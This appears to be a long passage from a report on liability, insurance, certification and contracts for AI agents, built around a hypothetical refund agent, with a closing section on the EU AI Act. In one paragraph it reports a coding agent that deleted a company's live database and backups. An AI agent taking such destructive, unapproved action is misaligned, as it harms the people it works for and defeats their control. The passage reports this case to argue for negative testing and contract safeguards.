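The voice AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first to put an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for voice agents into effect. It says certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. ElevenLabs' own agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but it does not report how many times they failed. Even a perfect result would not show how often the agents fail with ordinary customers, because the tests were attacks based on known AI failures.

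ElevenLabs' certificate does not cover all of the more than three million agents on its platform, so a customer that builds an agent there needs separate certification. ElevenLabs says the platform's safeguards take a customer up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer had an agent for property enquiries certified in four weeks. The remaining work matters because the customer adds its own instructions, data and tools.

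AIUC claimed at its launch that its policies would cover losses of up to $50 million, Coverager reported. An individual builder may have bought far less cover, and ElevenLabs' announcement does not give its limit. The retailer should ask the builder what its limit is, what the policy excludes and whether other customers' claims could use up the same cover.

### When the agent changes

An agent can change during the year its certificate is valid. If the builder switches models the day after a quarterly test, AIUC may not test the new version for three months, during which the refund agent would handle about 12,500 requests.

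AIUC-1 requires some internal checks. The builder must decide which changes need formal approval, such as switching to a new model or removing a guardrail, and test those changes before release. These checks are useful, but they leave the builder testing its own product.

In its comments to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC, like IMDA, recommended a new assessment after any material change, including changes to permissions, spending authority or type of customer. The firm would normally need to repeat only the tests that the change affects, if it can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

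For example, the retailer might raise the agent's payment limit from €200 to €2,000. The builder's tests for made-up answers would probably still be relevant, but evidence about the old limit would be of little use in judging the new risk. The retailer would need to test the new limit and decide again whether to accept the residual risk. If it connected a new customer database, it would need to repeat the tests for data leaks.

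UL Solutions has a stricter notice rule for its management-system certificates. A customer must report relevant changes, including changes to models, data, intended purpose or major suppliers, before putting them into use. UL Solutions then decides whether more checks are needed. A certificate becomes invalid if the customer does not give this notice, although a retailer might not find out immediately.

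A retailer should therefore compare the agent it is about to use with the one described in the audit report. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to identify which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

### One company with several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The builder chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. According to Zeltser, Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

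AIUC earns more when more companies get certified, which could tempt it to loosen the standard or overlook a weak result. An auditor that wants repeat business may also be lenient with a builder. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. This argument depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears. Coverager reported AIUC's claim that major insurers back its policies, so those insurers may bear most of them.

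Suppose AIUC earns €40,000 from certifying a doubtful agent whose faults add €60,000 in expected claims that the premium does not cover. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would expect to lose €20,000 and should refuse the certificate. If it paid only 10% of them, it would expect to gain €34,000. The insurers could restore AIUC's incentive to refuse by checking its work or cancelling their backing after bad results.

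Insurance also gives AIUC no direct reason to prevent harm that the policy excludes or that nobody claims for, such as an address leak the victim never discovers. AIUC's reply is therefore more convincing for large, visible losses than for leaks and wrongful refusals.

Management-system certification divides the roles among more organisations. An international organisation publishes ISO/IEC 42001, separate companies certify against it, and accreditation bodies check those companies. The customer still pays the certifier, so some conflict of interest remains. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing approaches to AI auditing can be actively harmful and that the field needs boards to oversee its standards.

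AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assessors or test methods could give many firms the same false confidence. A separate board could reduce this conflict of interest by controlling the standard and assigning the auditors, while AIUC continued to test and insure agents.

### Pricing a risk with little history

An insurer usually sets a premium by estimating the probability and size of future claims, then adding its costs and a margin. For the agent builder with a 2% annual chance of causing €3 million of harm, expected claims are €60,000 a year. But an insurer can't easily estimate that chance when few companies have bought such policies.

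If an insurer has covered 20 similar agents for a year without a claim, the 95% upper limit on the annual chance of a claim is still about 14% per agent. At €3 million per claim, expected annual claims could be anywhere from almost nothing to €417,000 per agent. After 3,000 agent-years without a claim, the upper limit on expected annual claims would be only about €3,000 per agent.

Insurers can use test results to supplement this history. ElevenLabs says AIUC's tests produce the risk profiles that insurers need. But tests mostly measure frequent, small mistakes, which a large retailer could budget for.

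Insurance is more useful for rare, expensive failures that trials can't rule out. The insurer can examine controls such as the payment limit, exclude some losses, leave the first part of each loss with the customer, or cap what it pays. A €500,000 cap lowers the upper estimate for the 20-agent example from €417,000 to about €70,000.

Pricing is even harder when agents share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 2% annual chance of a €3 million claim. It expects 20 claims a year, costing €60 million. If the failures are independent, it will face more than 30 claims only about once in 80 years. But if a single fault in a shared model triggers every claim, the insurer has a 2% chance each year of losing €3 billion. The average annual loss is still €60 million, but no ordinary reserve would cover a €3 billion loss.

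An insurer therefore needs to know which model each agent uses and whether its builder has a certificate. AIUC recommended that financial firms and regulators track how many institutions depend on the same model or agent platform.

### What business insurance now excludes

Many US insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is unrelated to the body behind ISO/IEC 42001. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that since January 2026 the office has offered forms that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. This insurance mainly covers claims by other people for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as libel.

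The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes all of these if they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some invasions of privacy. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to insurance for products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to add these forms, so two retailers with similar policies may have different cover.

In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement coverage from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed by the state where it sells the policy. By September, the exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). These figures show that insurers are using the exclusions, but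 not what share of businesses the exclusions affect.

The large insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to S&P Global, citing the Financial Times. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through errors and omissions policies, which cover claims that a company's professional mistake caused a customer to lose money. An agent builder might rely on such a policy if a retailer sued over mistaken refunds.

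Other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this can lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims.

Insurers and policyholders can still disagree about whether an explicit exclusion applies to a loss. In the double refund example, a language model requests the payment and ordinary software sends it again after a delay. The insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI, while the policyholder could blame the payment connection. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

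Insurers have begun to sell separate cover for this gap. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that covers some agent liabilities outside standard cyber and general liability insurance, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). A retailer should check its existing policies before launching an agent, then decide whether to buy extra cover, reduce the agent's permissions or bear any loss itself.

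### Whether certification lowers losses

No good public evidence yet shows that certified agents cause smaller losses than similar uncertified agents. AIUC's submission describes its controls and ElevenLabs reports how many tests it ran, but neither compares losses. Insurers' willingness to cover certified agents is some evidence of confidence, but only weak evidence of safety, because low payment caps and broad exclusions could also make this coverage attractive to sell.

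Simply comparing certified agents with uncertified ones could mislead. Careful builders may be more likely to seek certification, so their agents might have fewer accidents even if certification had no effect. Certified builders may also sell to larger customers with more money at risk, which would make certification look less effective than it is.

The comparison would also need many agents. If certification halved the annual chance of a serious claim from 2% to 1%, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Insurers could pool their claims data to reach that number sooner. Until then, AIUC could help by publishing agents' failure rates from before and after builders fixed the faults its tests found.

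### The comparison with self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 offers a stronger form of certification. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself, and each authorisation names a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that answers for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of meeting its obligations. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

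Under the Act, the person behind the wheel is also generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, though they may have to take over when the vehicle signals them to. The Act therefore transfers some legal responsibility away from that person, which a private certificate such as AIUC-1 cannot do.

The system relies on several conditions that a general-purpose agent does not meet.

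| Condition | Self-driving vehicle | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| A defined task | Driving on roads | Almost any work on a computer |
| A standard for good performance | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | No single standard for all tasks |
| Limits on where it operates | Authorisation for particular places and circumstances | Each deployer chooses the tools, data and permissions |
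| One company that answers for it | The authorised self-driving entity | A developer, a builder and a deployer each control part of it |
| A way to identify it | A number plate | Often nothing visible to a third party |
| Insurance for victims | Compulsory motor insurance | No general requirement |

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle normally pays the victim first and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. This helps injured people because they do not have to work out whether the sensor, the software or the vehicle's owner caused the crash. A similar rule for the refund agent would let the person with the leaked address claim from one insurer while the companies argued over blame.

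A narrow agent meets more of the conditions than a general one. A regulator could, for example, authorise an agent to pay refunds of up to €200 at named retailers and compare its error rate with that of competent clerks. The builder might be the best company to hold responsible for the agent's design, but it could not reasonably be held responsible for a retailer that secretly raised the limit or supplied false refund rules. The regulator would need to specify in the authorisation which changes make the retailer responsible.

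Under a proposal for certified delegation, an agent would need a certificate backed by insurance or a bond (money or a guarantee set aside to pay claims) before it could act on someone's behalf. The other party to a transaction could then check that the agent had authority and that funds were available if it caused harm.

This would give builders with too few assets a reason to take care. If the builder with €300,000 had to buy full insurance, and taking the €20,000 precaution cut the premium by €60,000, the builder would save €40,000. The insurer would need evidence that the precaution was in place, which a certificate could provide.

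Compulsory insurance could also exclude small builders. A €60,000 premium would use up the whole annual fee from the retailer in the example. A regulator could reduce this problem by tying the required cover to the agent's action-space, so that an agent with read-only access or a low payment limit needs much less.

Certified delegation also requires a reliable way to identify agents and check their authority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on this through its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. It does not certify agents or require anyone to insure them, so a builder that wants a certificate must still rely on schemes such as AIUC-1.

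## Contracts between vendors and customers

The builder's insurance helps the retailer only if the builder owes the retailer money, which depends largely on their contract. A contract can also assign work before launch, such as testing the agent or reporting a change of model. Standard software terms set out in detail who pays but include little about this work.

### How standard terms place the risk

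Businesses often buy agents on terms that lawyers wrote for ordinary software. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy agents, explains how these terms leave most of the risk with the customer:

- The vendor supplies the software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for the job.
- The customer agrees not to rely on what the software produces.
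- A liability cap limits the vendor's total payments, usually to the fees the customer has paid.
- The vendor does not pay for lost profits, lost data or indirect losses.
- The vendor's indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses from a specified kind of claim) covers intellectual property claims and little else.

A vendor's warning against relying on the output makes sense for a draft letter, which someone can read before sending. But an agent that issues refunds pays them before anyone checks, and having a clerk check every payment first would remove most of the benefit of using the agent.

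An agent's builder must first accept the model developer's terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for deciding whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The terms have no separate clause on actions. For trial versions, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability to $1,000 or one year's fees, whichever is less.

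Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access and authority to give agents and are "responsible for actions they [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must also set limits, review what the agents do, watch their own accounts and report payment errors to the bank or payment provider.

Docker (2026) has some of the broadest wording. It makes tools that programmers use to package and run software, and now sells services in which agents can run. Its August terms make the customer alone responsible for an agent's actions, "regardless of whether the action was anticipated, authorized in advance, or foreseeable".

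| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None ("as is") | The service matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | None ("as is") |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Cap on the customer's liability | The same, except for indemnities | The same, except for indemnities and unpaid fees | None |
| Claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | US patents and copyright, but not for anything an agent produces or does |
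| Claims the customer covers | Its own data and breaches of the usage rules | Its own applications and content, and breaches of the agreement | Any outsider's claim about an agent's actions |

The table's entries for OpenAI come mainly from the May 2025 version of its services agreement. That version removes the cap on liability for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct.

If the refund agent's builder used Docker's wording and the person whose address leaked sued the builder, the retailer would have to pay for the builder's defence and any damages, without limit. This is easier to justify for Docker's usual customers than for the retailer, because Docker's customers choose which files and networks an agent can reach and so control much of the risk. But the wording also covers faults in Docker's own AI assistant that no customer setting could have prevented.

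Some vendors accept more liability. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* reports that the software company Splunk appears to remain liable for defects in its agent features and for its own gross negligence. It also notes that the bank JPMorgan Chase holds people responsible for agents they send to its website, even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". The retailer could therefore face one disclaimer from the company that sold it the agent and another from a company whose systems the agent uses. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors vendors' terms, so it has an interest in making the trend look alarming.

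### A loss of €400,000

Suppose the refund agent pays out €400,000 by mistake before anyone stops it. Of this, €150,000 is in payments above the €200 limit the retailer had set, and €250,000 is in refunds within the limit to people who were not owed them. The table shows the most the retailer could recover under different contracts if it can prove its claim.

| Contract | Builder pays at most | Retailer bears at least |
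|---|---|---|
| The builder disclaims all responsibility for the agent's actions | €0 | €400,000 |
| Cap of one year's fees | €60,000 | €340,000 |
| The same cap, plus a separate €300,000 cap for unauthorised actions | €210,000 | €190,000 |

With the separate cap, the builder pays the full €150,000 for the unauthorised payments and €60,000 towards the rest. If every mistaken payment had been unauthorised, the builder would pay €300,000 and the retailer would bear €100,000. Lawyers call this kind of higher limit a super cap.

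The retailer can argue that the refunds are a direct loss. It will have more trouble recovering the profit it loses if customers leave after the story gets out, because standard terms usually exclude lost profits.

Proving a claim against the vendor of an agent is difficult. *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, a guide by the English law firm Bristows, uses the example of a retailer's agent that issues refunds. English law implies a duty to use reasonable care and skill into the contract between the retailer and the vendor, unless they exclude it. The duty concerns how the vendor developed the agent, so a careful vendor can meet it even if the agent makes bad decisions. The retailer must show that the vendor breached the duty and that the breach caused the loss, even though the agent may behave differently when someone repeats the same request.

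The disclaimer might not hold up, however. Bristows is unsure how courts will treat such a disclaimer when the agent works without human checkpoints, because English courts are reluctant to read a contract in a way that leaves a party's main obligation almost empty. A retailer would still be unwise to rely on winning that argument.

The cap also affects how much the builder spends on safety before launch. If there is a 10% chance of the €400,000 loss in a year, and a €10,000 test would prevent it, the test saves €40,000 on average. The builder's own share of that saving is only €6,000 under the ordinary cap and nothing under a full disclaimer, so it is better off skipping the test. With the separate cap, the builder saves €21,000, and the test is worth running. In this example, any arrangement that makes the builder pay more than €100,000 of the loss is enough to make the test worthwhile.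 The calculation leaves out the customers the builder might lose after a public failure, a risk that could persuade it to run the test anyway.

Raising the cap above the €300,000 that the builder owns gains the retailer nothing unless the builder has insurance.

This problem gets worse when many retailers rely on the same model. If the builder has 20 retailers as customers and a fault in the model costs each of them €400,000, they lose €8 million in total. Under ordinary caps, the builder owes them €1.2 million. If the builder pays the developer €100,000 a year for the model, it can recover at most that amount under terms like Anthropic's. Together with its own €300,000, the builder could pay the retailers €400,000, or 5% of what they lost.

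### The argument over caps

Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. As Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* explains, they argue that the customer's data and instructions shape the results, that AI output is inherently uncertain, and that unlimited liability is out of proportion to the fee. In the example, full liability would add €40,000 in expected costs to a €60,000 contract. The builder would have to raise its price to about €100,000, and the retailer might prefer to save that money and set a payment limit for €1,000. A retailer that expects full repayment also has less reason to set a payment limit.

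Customers argue that the vendor chose to use AI, selected the model and is best placed to test it. Morgan Lewis compares a security flaw in AI-written code with one written by a programmer. A customer that could hold the vendor responsible for the programmer's flaw will see no reason to excuse the same flaw in AI-written code.

Customers can also object that a year's fees have little to do with the size of the risk. The refund agent costs €60,000 a year but could pay out €2 million in that time if it approved every request, at €40 each. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) adds that neither side can yet model the risk well. This uncertainty is a reason to cap liability, since no company can sensibly price an unlimited promise, but it doesn't justify setting the cap at one year's fees.

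Both law firms suggest dividing the risk according to what each party controls. Morgan Lewis would make the vendor responsible for meeting the specification and testing properly, and the customer responsible for its data, its instructions and any changes it makes. Mayer Brown warns that this is hard to apply because many failures have causes that no single party fully controls. For example, if the refund agent invents a rule for a case the retailer's policy doesn't cover, the builder can blame the gap in the policy and the retailer can blame the agent for not asking.

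A moderate cap, with a higher cap for unauthorised actions, seems the best compromise. It keeps the retailer careful about its own rules and data and gives the builder a reason to enforce the limits it agreed to.

### How common these terms are

The best public figures on vendor liability caps are from before most companies used agents. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) analyses 880 vendor standard forms, 117 customer standard forms and 289 negotiated agreements, all for low-risk IT deals under US law. The data come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

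| Term | Vendors' forms | Customers' forms | Negotiated agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 97% | 47% | 93% |
| Separate cap for certain claims | Over 6% | Under 1% | Over 32% |
| Some claims outside the cap | 43% | 13% | Over 75% |
| Limits on the types of loss the vendor pays for | Nearly 100% | Under 29% | Over 94% |

Negotiation seldom removes the liability cap, but it often produces exceptions. The cap was 12 months' fees in 39% of the negotiated agreements, a higher fixed amount in roughly 30%, and a lower fixed amount in only 3.5%. Separate caps mostly covered data, confidentiality and indemnities. A separate cap for an agent's unauthorised actions would extend this practice to a new kind of claim.

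Several widely repeated percentages about AI contracts come from *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack for a Stanford legal technology centre. The article, which also uses TermScout's data, compares AI vendors with sellers of ordinary online software.

| Term | AI vendors | Online software |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
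| Promise that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack also found that 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for outsiders' intellectual property claims.

Mack calls the AI contracts "a sampling" and does not say how many there were. All of Mack's percentages for AI vendors would fit a sample of 24 contracts, but they would also fit a much larger one. If there were 24, the 17% who promised to comply with the law would be four vendors, and the true share could be from about 7% to 36%. The upper end is the same as the figure for ordinary software.

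The figures on caps are also weak evidence that AI vendors are unusual. In the 2022 data, 97% of vendors' forms had a cap, a higher share than Mack found among AI vendors. The difference in promises about documentation is larger and probably more meaningful, but a major developer can make that promise, as OpenAI did in its 2025 agreement.

Mack's 88% is the share of AI vendors that cap liability at any level, but State of AI's *The GC's AI Vendor Contract Red Lines* reports it as the share that cap liability at one month's subscription fee, and credits the law firm Jones Walker. The difference matters because a cap of one month's fee for the refund agent would be €5,000, while a cap of one year's fees would be €60,000.

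### Duties before launch

A retailer may find it easier to get a vendor to accept specific duties than a higher cap on liability. In its guide *Agentic AI contracts*, the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers thinks vendors are unlikely to accept blanket liability for what an agent does. They may accept liability for failing to test or monitor the agent or keep recent backups, because they control those things. Vendors already make similar promises about cybersecurity.

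The table applies clauses that lawyers recommend to the refund agent. The consequences in the last column are one possible version.

| Clause | The builder | The retailer | If the builder falls short or the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | Blocks forbidden actions in the software | Lists them, such as payments above €200 | The builder pays for forbidden actions, up to the higher cap |
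| Known failures | Discloses faults it has found and not fixed | Decides which ones it can tolerate | The retailer can cancel and recover its fees |
| Proof of concept | Runs the agent on a small scale | Compares the results with agreed criteria | The retailer leaves without a long commitment |
| Acceptance test | Prepares the agent and fixes faults | Supplies past claims and judges the results | The builder repeats the test at its own expense; after a second failure, the retailer can cancel |
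| Audit and test access | Keeps logs and provides a test copy | Inspects the logs and runs its own trials | The builder bears the loss if missing logs leave the cause unclear |
| Model changes | Gives 30 days' notice | Tests the new version and approves it | The builder restores the old version and pays for losses from an unapproved change |
| Right to refuse launch | Waits for written approval | Has a named manager approve or refuse | The retailer pays for the trial but not for a year's service |

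The limits on authority make the retailer's claim much easier to prove. If the contract forbids payments above €200, a payment of €900 is a breach no matter how carefully the builder worked. Lander & Rogers recommend that the binding specification list prohibited actions, including deleting data and altering audit logs. They also want a named person to sign before anyone gives the agent a new tool or permission. Without this step, the retailer's own staff could widen the agent's authority, and the two companies could then disagree about which payments were unauthorised.

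Lander & Rogers illustrate the danger with PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups, and PocketOS had to rebuild its records from a three-month-old copy, emails and calendars. A contract could have required the vendor to show before launch that the agent refused to delete data without human approval. Lander & Rogers call this negative testing and suggest that the customer accept the agent only if it passes these tests.

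A clause that requires a builder to disclose known failures should also require it to hand over the results of specified tests, because a builder that tests very little will have few known failures to disclose. The law firm Bristows thinks that "good industry practice", a standard in many contracts, may already include documenting an agent's known limitations for users.

A proof of concept lets the retailer see how the agent works before committing to a full contract, but Bristows cautions that a successful trial does not guarantee later performance. The acceptance test needs a stricter standard. Because an agent can handle the same request differently each time, Mayer Brown suggests measuring its performance on an agreed set of cases and setting thresholds for accuracy and speed.

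The companies also need to agree on an acceptable risk that the test will pass a bad agent or fail a good one. If an agent can make up to three wrong decisions in 300 and pass, one that errs on 2% of requests has a 15% chance of passing, and one that errs on 0.5% has a 7% chance of failing. More trials reduce both risks, so the contract should settle who pays for them. In the earlier example, the retailer could pay the builder €10,000 to run the test that the builder would otherwise skip. Under the ordinary cap, this would save the retailer €34,000 in expected losses.

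A builder can fail a test because of the customer, for example if the retailer supplies past claims too late or refuses access to a copy of its payment system. Mayer Brown recommends listing these dependencies in the contract. The builder should report the problem promptly, explain its effect, continue with unaffected work and show that the problem caused the failure. Otherwise, the builder could use a minor delay by the retailer to excuse a serious fault in the agent.

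Audit rights help the retailer prove why a payment went wrong. Mayer Brown's list of useful records includes the agent's logs, tool calls, instructions, test results and model version. The retailer needs access to them even after the contract ends, because a dispute may start later. Developers' standard terms give customers much less. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers request its latest audit reports once a year, but those cover security, not how the model behaves.

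The clause on model changes is difficult for a builder to honour because it depends on the developer. Under the same OpenAI agreement, the company notifies customers only if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. A new model could be better at most tasks and worse at following refund limits without triggering a notice. Even when a notice comes, five business days are too few to repeat the 22-day supervised trial. The builder should therefore promise 30 days' notice only if the developer lets it stay on a fixed version of the model for that long.

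The right to refuse launch is useful only if the retailer can afford to use it. A retailer that owes the full €60,000 whether or not it launches will be tempted to accept an agent it doubts. But if it owes nothing, the builder could do weeks of unpaid work for a customer that changes its mind. A fair compromise is for a retailer that refuses launch to pay only for the trial. The contract should also name someone who can suspend the agent immediately after launch.

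A small retailer probably cannot get all of these clauses. Clifford Chance notes that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may have no chance to negotiate. Lander & Rogers expects customers to have more influence over smaller companies that build or customise agents, but those companies often cannot get matching promises from the large developers they depend on. For a €60,000 contract, the retailer should probably focus on the payment limit, notice of model changes and the right to refuse launch.

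### Buying a result instead of software

The retailer could instead pay another company to handle its refunds. Mayer Brown distinguishes between a company that configures AI tools itself, one that hires an integrator to build agents in its own systems, and one that outsources the whole task to a provider that uses agents. Outsourcing gives the retailer less control, but the provider can commit to a business result.

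A provider might charge a retailer €2 a request for 50,000 requests a year, or €100,000 in total, and promise that no more than 0.5% of them, or 250, will end in a mistaken refund. If the agent makes 750 such mistakes at €40 each, the provider repays the retailer for the 500 above the limit, or €20,000. The retailer does not have to show that the provider was careless or find out which component failed. The provider also has a reason to spend up to €20,000 on preventing those 500 mistakes, by improving the agent or adding clerks.

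A provider that pays for mistaken refunds but not for wrongful refusals can save money by refusing more claims. The contract therefore needs a second target for wrongful refusals, and the retailer has to check a sample of refusals itself, because the provider has little reason to find its own mistakes.

Payment by results can have similar effects in other contracts. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer that gains $100 a month for each second cut from a process and pays the integrator a $50 bonus for each of those seconds. An integrator working on the refund agent could earn such a bonus by removing a fraud check. The customer can prevent this by making the bonus depend on accuracy as well as speed.

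Outsourcing still leaves the customer exposed to large losses. If the provider's liability is capped at one year's fees, it would pay at most €100,000 of the €400,000 loss. The retailer would bear at least €300,000 and have less control over the payment limit than if it ran the agent itself. A managed service therefore protects customers better against frequent, measurable mistakes than against rare, large losses.

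An integrator is somewhere in between. Mayer Brown suggests an integrator that chooses the model and tools should take more responsibility for how they perform together. If the retailer insists on a different model against the integrator's advice, the integrator will reasonably want not to be held responsible for failures caused by that choice. Integrators may also prefer tools from companies they have alliances with, so the retailer should ask about these alliances before letting an integrator choose.

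### Public purchasing

Public bodies buy enough software to ask for terms that a retailer could not. In the EU, the European Commission offers them voluntary model clauses for buying AI. The March 2025 version has a full set for high-risk systems, which face the AI Act's strictest duties, and a lighter set for other AI. The clauses set out the supplier's duties to its customer on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. They leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a public body could adopt all of them and still agree to cap the supplier's liability at one year's fees.

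US federal agencies can buy AI services through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) arranges. Anthropic has a separate version of its commercial terms for these buyers. An older version of OpenAI's terms for these agencies applied the company's policies as they stood when the agreement began, and later material changes took effect only if the agency agreed.

By contrast, Anthropic's ordinary business terms let the company change them with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's older wording gave agencies more protection, but an agency could still agree to the new policies simply by using a new service. An employee who tried a new agent feature might therefore have accepted rules that the agency's lawyers had never read. The wording also covered changes to OpenAI's policies, not changes in how the model behaves, so an agency that wants to test each new model still needs a clause like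 the one for the refund agent.

### People outside the contract

A contract binds only the companies that agree to it. The person whose address the refund agent revealed never accepted a cap or a disclaimer, so neither limits what that person can legally claim. If the contract has a clause like Docker's, which gives outsiders no right to enforce it, that person cannot use its promises either. The retailer and the builder can only decide which of them pays in the end. If the retailer has promised to cover the builder's losses but goes bankrupt, the builder may still have to pay.

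The companies also cannot agree to remove duties that the law imposes. According to Clifford Chance, some countries do not allow a contract to exclude certain liabilities, such as those for death or injury caused by negligence and for some breaches of consumer, employment and data protection law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker limit their liability only as far as the law permits.

Companies can still divide the work of complying with the law. Docker, for instance, takes responsibility for complying with AI laws that apply to providing its AI features in general, and leaves the customer responsible for laws that apply to the customer's particular use. The retailer could likewise pay the builder to keep the records that a regulator may request. If the builder loses them, the retailer may have a claim for breach of contract, but the regulator may still hold the retailer responsible.

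## How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives duties to every company in an agent's supply chain, and the companies generally cannot contract out of them. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU, and systems whose output people use there.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the Act's strictest duties and changed what companies must tell one another.

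### The three roles

The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls this deliberate, since a definition based on today's technology would soon need updating. An agent still counts as an AI system because it works with some autonomy and its output affects its surroundings. If the agent runs on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately.

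| Role in the Act | In the refund case | Main duties before sale or use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Model developer | Document the model, inform builders about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of an AI system | Software company | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; for a high-risk system, meet a long list of requirements and assess compliance |
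| Deployer | Retailer | For a high-risk system, follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee it and inform those it affects |

Developers of the most capable models must also test them, protect them from attackers, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice explains how these developers can comply.

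A retailer that builds a refund agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

The developer's duty to inform covers only companies that build systems on the model. The software company can therefore ask the developer what the model does badly. The retailer has no such right and has to get the information from the software company.

The Act requires little else for the refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, the software company has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Cobalt notes that the amendment did not postpone these transparency duties. Both companies must also help their staff learn about AI. The Act does not require either company to test whether the agent pays a refund twice or invents refund rules.

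The amendment makes it easier to test whether the agent refuses more claims from some ethnic groups, though the Act does not require this test. To run it, the companies may need data on ethnic origin, which EU law protects strictly. They may now use such data to look for serious bias even in ordinary systems, if no other data would work and they delete it afterwards.

### When an agent is high-risk

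An agent can be high-risk for two reasons. It may perform a safety function in a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. Or its provider may intend it for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples.

Annex III lists high-risk systems by purpose, so an agent's autonomy and the range of actions it can take have little effect on its classification. Nannini and colleagues class a recruitment agent that ranks CVs as high-risk. They class a customer service agent that pays refunds as high-risk only if it takes part in credit or insurance decisions. They do not list coding agents as high-risk, although some have deleted live databases.

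A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. Software that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so an agent that scores applicants remains high-risk.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, human involvement, such as a recruiter approving the agent's choices, does not affect its risk classification.

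The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also cover general-purpose agents, which can do many kinds of office work. Under the draft, an agent that its builder presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the builder consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the builder's examples or marketing promote them.

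For example, a builder that advertises "an agent for every department" and shows it ranking CVs in a video could not rely on a line in its terms that forbids hiring decisions. The rule seems sensible, because otherwise a builder could profit from high-risk uses while leaving its customers with all the duties.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 June, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark.

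### What the provider of a high-risk agent must do

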